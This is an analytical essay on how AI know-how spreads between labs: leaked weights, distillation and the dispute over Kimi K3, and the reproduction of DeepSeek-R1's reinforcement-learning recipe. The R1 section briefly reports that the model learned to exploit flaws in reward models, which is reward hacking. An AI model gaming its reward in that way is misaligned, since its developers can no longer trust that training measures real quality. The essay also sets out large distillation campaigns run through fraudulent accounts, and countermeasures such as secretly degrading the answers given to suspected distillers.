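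In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an older Mistral model. He said Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2. Mistral had therefore improved Meta's published weights enough to sell the result, which is better evidence of general improvement than the coding examples. But two of Mistral's founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had helped create the original LLaMA at Meta, so they knew far more about the model than its files contained.

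Labs now guard their best weights more carefully. A RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It also describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. With a cap of ten megabits per second, for example, copying out a terabyte would take more than nine days, compared with 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, which gives the lab more time to notice. Export controls can bar a lab from sending weights abroad, but they do nothing about copies already there.

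The owner's best protection after a leak may be that the copy goes out of date. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A thief who copied any other leading model on its release day would have had the best model for even less time.

Free models take somewhat longer to catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models on sets of benchmarks suited to their period. The open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months, respectively. In the previous period, an open model took about eight and a half months to match the first version of o1. On these figures, stolen Opus 4.5 weights would have stayed ahead of every free model for less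 than five months.

Benchmarks probably make that period look too short, since labs can train for the kinds of tasks in well-known tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on people's votes between pairs of answers, found the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. That lead can grow even while open models take less time to catch up with any given closed model.

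How much the age of a model's weights matters depends on what the receiver wants them for. Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on its classified network three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but the newer model's release did not make o3 less useful to a weapons physicist. A company that sells access to models has less time to use them. Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6* records that Doubleword stopped hosting the model on 30 October 2026, about six months after the model's release, and recommended that customers move to GLM 5.3.

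## Distillation: Apple's licence for Gemini and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation lets a lab learn from a rival's model without obtaining its weights. One model (the student) trains on the outputs or internal values of another (the teacher). Labs routinely distil their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. When the two models belong to different companies, the student can pick up some of the teacher's abilities while the teacher's code, data and staff stay with its owner. If the student can pick up most of those abilities, the claim that AI know-how is hard to move is much weaker.

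### Probabilities and text

At each position in a text, the teacher gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*(*i*), called a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities with *p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(*z*(*j*)). The student has its own probabilities, *q*(*i*). In the 2015 paper that gave distillation its name, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained the student to match the teacher's whole distribution. The usual loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

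KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*))

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ.

A lab that has only the teacher's text doesn't know *p*. It knows which token *y* the teacher wrote at each position, so it trains the student with the ordinary pre-training loss, cross-entropy, which is −log *q*(*y*). Most of what people now call distillation between companies works this way. Companies sell developers access to a model through an interface called an API. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method is impossible through an API because an API doesn't expose the information the method needs.

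An example with a three-token vocabulary and the text "The sky is" shows what gets lost. Training changes the student's logit for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| | blue | grey | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Push on the student, full probabilities | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
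| Push on the student, teacher wrote "blue" | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Training on the teacher's full probabilities (a KL divergence of 0.34, using natural logarithms) makes the student slightly more likely to produce "grey". Training on only the word "blue" makes the student less likely to produce "grey", even though the teacher gives "grey" a higher probability than the student does.

Text sampled from the teacher gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of its probabilities. If the teacher completed the sentence many times, it would write "grey" a quarter of the time and "green" one time in twenty, and the average training update would equal the one from the full probabilities. The standard error of an estimated probability *p* from *n* samples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so estimating the 5% for "green" with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 completions of the same sentence.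 Real training text almost never repeats exactly the same context, so the student has to pool what it learns from similar ones, which works well for common patterns and badly for rare ones.

Full probabilities take up a lot of storage, however. Google's open model Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so at two bytes each, the teacher's probabilities would take up half a megabyte per position, or more than 500 terabytes for a billion positions. According to Google's technical report, the student instead learned from 256 tokens at each position, drawn in proportion to the teacher's probabilities.

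Access to the probabilities also allows on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position. A student trained only on the teacher's text seldom sees how to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher seldom makes them. On-policy distillation corrects the student at each token of its own faulty attempt. An API customer can have the teacher grade the attempt, but a grade is one number for perhaps thousands of tokens.

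### Tokenizers and hidden traits

The KL formula compares *p*(*i*) with *q*(*i*) for the same token *i*, so both models must use the same vocabulary. The teacher's tokenizer might split "grandmother" into "grand" and "mother", and the student's into "gran", "dm" and "other". The teacher then has a probability for "mother" after "grand", but the student has no token that ends at "grand", so it has no matching probability. Google avoided the problem by giving Gemma 3 the tokenizer of Gemini 2.0. A rival with an existing model would have to retrain it on the teacher's vocabulary, or match up the two sets of probabilities approximately.

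A student model can train on text from any teacher, because the student's own tokenizer splits that text into tokens. This makes the cruder form of distillation, training on the teacher's text, the more portable one. It works despite the differences in architecture and vocabulary that stop two labs from merging their weights.

A student model may pick up some of its teacher's traits from text whose meaning has nothing to do with them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, discarded every response that contained anything besides numbers, and trained a student on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal, but only if the two had the same base model or closely matched ones. They explained this with a proof that if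 both models start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. There is no reason to expect this if they start from different weights.

If the effect were strong, it would favour a licensee, which could start its student from the teacher's own weights and inherit traits that don't appear in transcripts. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards, with the size of LoRA addition that produced the strongest effect. The figure was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the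 standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. Labs that train frontier models can adjust every weight, so hidden traits are probably a minor part of what they gain or miss by distilling.

### Apple's access to Gemini

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. In March The Information reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the deal, that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres. The deal lets Apple make smaller models from Gemini for particular tasks or to run on its devices. Gruber (2026), who has long written about Apple, was not surprised. He thought the clearest sign of a deep arrangement was Apple's right to run Gemini-based models in Private Cloud Compute, its data centres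 for AI requests.

If complete access includes the logits, Apple can train a student model on Gemini's full probabilities and on the student's own mistakes. If it includes the weights, Apple can also cut a smaller model out of Gemini's layers and use distillation to recover lost performance, which works much better than starting the student from random weights. Apple can run Gemini as often as its chips allow and read its full reasoning. An API customer gets the finished text, probabilities for at most a handful of likely tokens, and usually only a summary of the reasoning. The API's terms of service also normally forbid using the output to build a competing model.

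The companies did not announce a price, but Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion weights. That is less for a whole year than the $1.25 billion Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX for each month of computing power. Google can charge so little partly because it still has everything it shares with Apple, and partly because Apple wants a better assistant for its phones and is not trying to sell a rival to Gemini.

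It is hard to judge how well distillation works from the products Apple ships under the deal, because Apple can run Gemini itself for hard requests and a small distilled model for easy ones, and users can't tell which of them answered. The licence covers a finished teacher model. Apple's students can be cheaper than Gemini and better at Apple's chosen tasks, but to get a better teacher Apple needs either the next Gemini or its own training programme. A company with legal access to a model may also choose not to distil from it. Microsoft has broad rights to OpenAI's technology but decided not to distil from it for its own models.

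### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. On 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much larger figures:

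| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
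| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

The September figures total about 190 million. All the numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and has long argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, a Washington think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, describes the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

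The counts are also a loose measure of how much the labs learned. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek had Claude answer some of their own customers' requests, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the results for training. Most of Zhipu's exchanges cleaned up material it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and its practice tasks for RL. Alibaba's use is not distillation in the strict sense, but it may be worth as much, because a lab that can use a rival's model to write research code gains engineering skill it once had to hire an engineer for.

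Token counts give a better idea of scale. Responding to the February report in Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, so Lambert thought the two labs had enough to improve their models meaningfully. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter. At the same length per exchange, though, they would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the roughly four billion that Epoch AI estimates it takes to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. He may still be right that they had little effect, because a frontier lab already has plenty of such data. DeepSeek's July traffic is harder to dismiss because it involved 80 times as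 many exchanges in two weeks.

The US government went further than Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six companies of such campaigns and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It bases this description on the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Those are evidence of how much the companies wanted answers from Claude and other models, but a company may collect a great deal of data that improves its model only slightly.

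Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, eight months too late for R1 and after the period the advisory gives. The list omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the one R1 most resembled.

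The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families, since DeepSeek issued new versions of both during 2025. That would make some of the entries accurate, but not the claim about R1's origins. This claim matters most because R1 convinced much of the world that a lab with little compute could nearly catch up. The list for Moonshot also oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a licence that permits this kind of use. These mistakes don't discredit Anthropic's account, which is far more detailed, but the advisory adds little reliable evidence to it.

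### Fable 5 and the timing of Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests preferred its front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. The September advisory repeats the charge and calls the amount of Fable 5 data in K3's training "significant".

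Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). His starting date is too late. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Fable 5 was restricted on 12 June, so people were using it before then, and 1 July was the day it came back. Moonshot therefore had at least five weeks, though Fable was restricted for almost three of them.

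Five weeks is still far too short for pre-training, but it is long enough to add some examples to the later stages. Even so, Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that Fable 5 "likely had no impact". A lab uses a teacher's answers mainly during SFT, or just before it, to start the student off with good habits of reasoning. It then has to filter the results, generate more data with its own model, and run a great deal of RL. Moonshot should have been near the end of this process when Fable 5 arrived. Lambert also thinks using Fable 5 as a teacher throughout RL would have cost too much.

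In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, Mowshowitz says that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, and probably largely from Fable, but that this is nowhere near the whole story. Anthropic's report better supports Lambert's view on the choice of teacher. Anthropic says the campaigns it traced to Chinese labs were aimed at its Opus models, the tier below Fable. In the ten days of Moonshot's traffic that Anthropic describes in most detail, the great majority of requests went to Opus. Xian's joke doesn't apply to Opus, because versions of it had been available for many months.

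If Opus was the main teacher, K3 seems to have overtaken it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* summarises Moonshot's benchmark results, in which K3 generally beats Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. A distilled model can surpass its teacher, and Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet, which he believes Anthropic distilled from Opus, was the company's best model. But K3's lead over Opus 4.8 presumably came from something other than Opus, such as K3's size, Moonshot's own RL, or other teachers. The benchmarks may also overstate how good K3 is. Moonshot conceded in its announcement that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

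Measures of general ability can't settle how much distillation contributed to K3. SCSP reports scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index of ability. Mowshowitz notes that a preliminary score for K3 falls exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. This counts against the idea that Fable 5 gave K3 an unusual boost, but it isn't evidence that K3 owed little to distillation in general, because the earlier models may also have been distilled from American models. OpenAI would be well placed to recognise its own models' influence, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

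The likeliest account is that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude Opus, and that Fable 5 contributed little or nothing.

### How much a student gains

DeepSeek provided the best public test when it distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in January 2025. It fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and gave them no RL. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets out the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

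| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability, although R1 has 21 times as many weights, 671 billion in total. How much ability the smaller students lost depended on the subject. The 7-billion student scored only 1.5 points below the 32-billion student on MATH, but 17 points below it on the harder AIME. On GPQA, whose questions have four choices, the smallest student scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A worked solution can teach a method, but a small model has less room to store the scientific facts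 needed to apply it.

Distillation also worked better than large-scale RL for a model of this size. When DeepSeek applied RL directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, the model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% from imitating R1. Imitation transferred real capability with little compute because the student model skipped most of the search that had taught R1 to reason.

Epoch AI found that models reaching the students' scores through more pre-training needed several times as much compute for GPQA and several orders of magnitude more for MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a safe guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation contributed at most that reduction. People choosing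 between answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, but calls the evidence weak. The spending gap is larger than that. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made a lab's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Anthropic reports that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it does not quantify the gain.

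RL accounts for much of what remains. Training follows the average of *R*(*y*) ∇log *q*(*y*) over the student's own attempts, where *R*(*y*) is the score of an attempt *y* and ∇log *q*(*y*) is the change in the model's weights that makes *y* more likely. To use the teacher's attempts instead, a lab would have to multiply each one's contribution by *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*), the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. Suppose the student gives each token of a 1,000-token solution 90% of the probability that the teacher gives it. The ratio is then 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the example contributes essentially nothing. The student must therefore produce its own attempts, which, as Lambert points out, takes most of the compute in RL. A lab can take its starting point from a rival, but it has to supply the chips and practice tasks for the rest, and it has to know how to run RL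 at scale. Other teams had to work that out for themselves when they tried to reproduce R1's training.

Even the imitation stage takes skill. Lambert reports that training on answers from some teacher models unexpectedly makes a student model worse. The teams for Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and often got better results with a smaller model as the teacher. Choosing the prompts is now often the hardest part. So a lab that distils can do without much of the owner's know-how, but it needs a good deal of its own, which the Chinese labs evidently have.

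Several observers doubt that an end to distillation would stop Chinese labs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)*, an essay by an AI researcher, says that frontier models' answers are a very efficient way to start a student model's reasoning, but not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs, which lack the data that large technology companies get from their own users.

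Labs can also legally learn from open models, so an ability that reaches one good open model is available to everyone. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot had earlier trained on Claude's answers, some of Claude's habits may have returned to the United States in Inkling, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else could easily trace them.

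### Defences and their cost to users

The simplest defence against distillation is to hide the model's reasoning, because a student model learns more from it than from answers alone. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, even though early research on reasoning models had relied on it. Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding. Customers who would never train a model also lose out, because a summary may omit the step where an answer went wrong.

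Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. Developers can have innocent reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long history to save money. Customers whose accounts show signs of abuse may have to prove their identity or lose access.

More troublingly, the agencies' advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers so that the data becomes less useful. The harm to ordinary customers depends on how often the suspicion is wrong. If one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a classifier catches 99% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 accounts it would flag 99 distillers and 999 ordinary customers. A customer banned by mistake can complain, but one who gets slightly worse answers may never find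 out. Anthropic said in February that it wanted countermeasures that would not degrade the service for legitimate customers, and in September that it blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign.

Keeping the best model off the market works better than any of this. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a lab that withholds its models gives up the revenue that pays for its compute, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling API access soon.

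## Training recipes: reproducing DeepSeek-R1 from its paper

A student model trained on a rival's answers still needs reinforcement learning (RL) of its own. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a description of the RL behind R1. Eight weeks later, a team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported its attempt to follow that description in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team scored 30% on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, while DeepSeek had scored 47% with the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the same algorithm.

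The 17-point gap is a rare but imperfect measurement of how much a written recipe leaves out. DeepSeek had not released its training problems, so the team assembled 17,000 of its own, and some of the gap may come from the different data. But the team later passed DeepSeek's score by training on those same 17,000 problems and changing only the training method, so the data was probably not the main obstacle.

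### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made one of them, R1-Zero, by training the base version of its V3 model with RL alone. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

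R1 itself took more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate data for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 steps used rewards from models trained to predict human preferences, because the model began to exploit flaws in those reward models when it trained on them for longer.

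The RL algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer *i* a reward *r*(*i*). GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average score instead.

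Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Right answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training strongly raises the probability of the two right answers to a hard question and strongly lowers that of the two wrong answers to an easy one. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

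GRPO also uses clipping to limit how much training changes a token's probability. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answers. Training stops raising the token's probability once ρ passes 1 + ε, and stops lowering it once ρ falls below 1 − ε. GRPO also adds a penalty, with weight β, that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. The January paper gave this formula but not the values of ε and β.

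### From 30 to 50

Yu and colleagues changed one thing after another and recorded the AIME score each time:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | +2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% | +1 |
| Replace groups that give no signal | 50% | +8 |

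The individual gains are rough estimates. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and three of the five gains are smaller than that, although the team averaged its scores over 32 attempts at the test. The gains would probably also differ if the team had made the changes in another order.

Reasoning models write long answers, so training software cuts them off at a length limit and usually penalizes those that reach it. But an unfinished answer may contain sound reasoning, and penalizing it teaches the model to avoid that reasoning. Leaving these answers out of the calculation made training much steadier. The team later added a penalty that rises evenly from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

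*Clipping.* Early in training, the model's answers to a given question became nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse. The team traced it to the upper clipping limit. With ε at its usual value of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%, because its limit is 108%. The model therefore picks up unusual ideas slowly and soon settles on familiar ones. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it would have let training push the probability of unlikely tokens down to zero.

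The standard form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. As a result, long answers full of repetition or gibberish were barely penalized, and the model learned little from good long solutions. Weighting every token equally raised the score by only one point, but the team found that it made training more stable.

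Groups without a signal, in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, become more common as the model improves. If it has a 95% chance of solving a problem, all 16 of its answers will be right 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), and the computation used to generate them will contribute nothing to training. The team's software discards such groups and keeps generating until the batch contains only questions with both right and wrong answers. This was the most valuable change. The final version passed DeepSeek's 47% in half the training steps DeepSeek had used.

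The team also rewrote the training problems so that every answer was a whole number, a choice the table omits because it applied to every run. For example, it changed a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 to require the sum of 11, 2 and 6 instead. Programs that check mathematical answers can fail to recognise equivalent expressions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) audited four configurations of widely used checkers and found that they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form.

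### What a careful reader could have worked out

Two of the changes, which together brought nine of the 20 points, follow from the formula. Working through it shows that a group of eight right answers contributes nothing to training, and that tokens in short and long answers count differently. But only testing shows how much the changes matter. From the formula alone, dropping the useless groups looks like a minor efficiency gain.

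The team found the clipping problem by watching answers lose their variety during a run, though it is also simple arithmetic once somebody points it out. They had to find the value of 0.28 through trials. The trouble with unfinished answers would have been hardest to foresee, because punishing them seems reasonable. Yu and colleagues warn that even after careful analysis, a change often doesn't have the effect researchers expect.

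DeepSeek later disclosed much more in a revised version of its paper, which gives the clipping value for R1's first RL stage as 10 and says that the clip ratio "plays a crucial role in training". At that value, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 11% in one round. Getting it from 1% to 50% takes at least two rounds, compared with about 16 at Yu and colleagues' setting and 22 at the usual one. DeepSeek doesn't list a clipping value for the 32-billion-parameter run. If it used 10 there too, Yu and colleagues at ByteDance were right to raise the value but stayed far below DeepSeek's setting, and made up the difference by other means.

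The supplement to the version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists other settings for that run. Some match Yu and colleagues' settings, including 16 answers per question, 8,192 answers per round and 16 updates per round. But DeepSeek let the model write up to 32,768 tokens, 60% more than the ByteDance team did. Far fewer answers would have hit that limit, so DeepSeek may hardly have met the problem that lost the other team its first six points. If so, it had no reason to warn anyone about it. DeepSeek did notice that length mattered, because R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens partway through training.

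The two teams also handled the penalty for drifting from the starting model differently. A long training run moves a model far from its starting point, so this penalty hinders training. DeepSeek kept a small penalty but replaced the reference copy, against which drift is measured, with the latest model every 400 steps. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty.

As with the hosts of Kimi K2, most of the missing knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been written down but wasn't. DeepSeek's engineers knew their clipping value and thought it crucial, but they didn't publish it in January. By the time they disclosed it, other teams had found ways to do without it.

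### The same rewards on different models

A complete recipe may still fail on another lab's model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often had no effect on Meta's Llama 3 or on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

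Shao and colleagues traced the gain to something the Qwen model already did before RL. It wrote 65% of its solutions as computer code, which it couldn't run, and these solutions were correct more often than the others. Training on random rewards raised the share written as code above 90%. The researchers attributed the rise to clipping, which gives already common behaviour more room to grow, as Yu and colleagues had also found. A lab that tested a new reward on Qwen could therefore see a large gain, credit the reward, and get no gain from it on a different base model.

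Other researchers soon questioned the result. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several popular RL papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found many much too low. Better prompts or settings, without any training, could have produced part of the apparent gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

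This matters for the AIME scores too. Given the same partial prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 but none in AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter model, but it may well have been trained on some of the 2024 problems, in which case the scores of 47% and 50% both overstate its ability. The comparison between the two teams is less affected, because they used the same base model.

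Other researchers questioned the explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower scores under GRPO and PPO but left them unchanged under simpler algorithms, which suggests that the effect depends on the algorithm as much as the model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got gains from random rewards on Llama models as well, and argued that neither leaked tests nor clipping could explain them. In their view, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when a model is usually right.

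The best evidence that a recipe depends on the model is now a later experiment that avoids most of these objections. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% went through the same RL with correct rewards. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Both came from a single model's training, so differences in architecture or size can't explain the gap.

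Mao and colleagues also compared two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a more carefully chosen mixture of text. They trained both 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The later checkpoint had seen five billion (0.13%) more tokens, although it also started with a higher score (13.5% against 2.5%).

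The pair that started at 3.5% is more worrying for a lab that acquires a rival's RL recipe, because the lab could test its own base model beforehand, get the same score as the rival's, and still not know whether the recipe would work. To make it work, the lab might have to change the data it used months earlier.

### How quickly others caught up

None of this protected DeepSeek for long. The DAPO paper came out on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release on 20 January. Anthropic may have needed about as long to take over Colossus 1. Yu and colleagues also released their code and training problems, so the next team could start from their 50% result without having to work out the recipe again.

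However, they had only matched a side experiment. R1 itself scored far higher on the same test, and so did the Qwen model when DeepSeek distilled R1 into it. But in early March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size as the one in the experiment, which roughly equalled R1 on AIME 2024 after large-scale RL. Alibaba had been working on reasoning models since before R1 appeared, so it owed only part of this result to DeepSeek.

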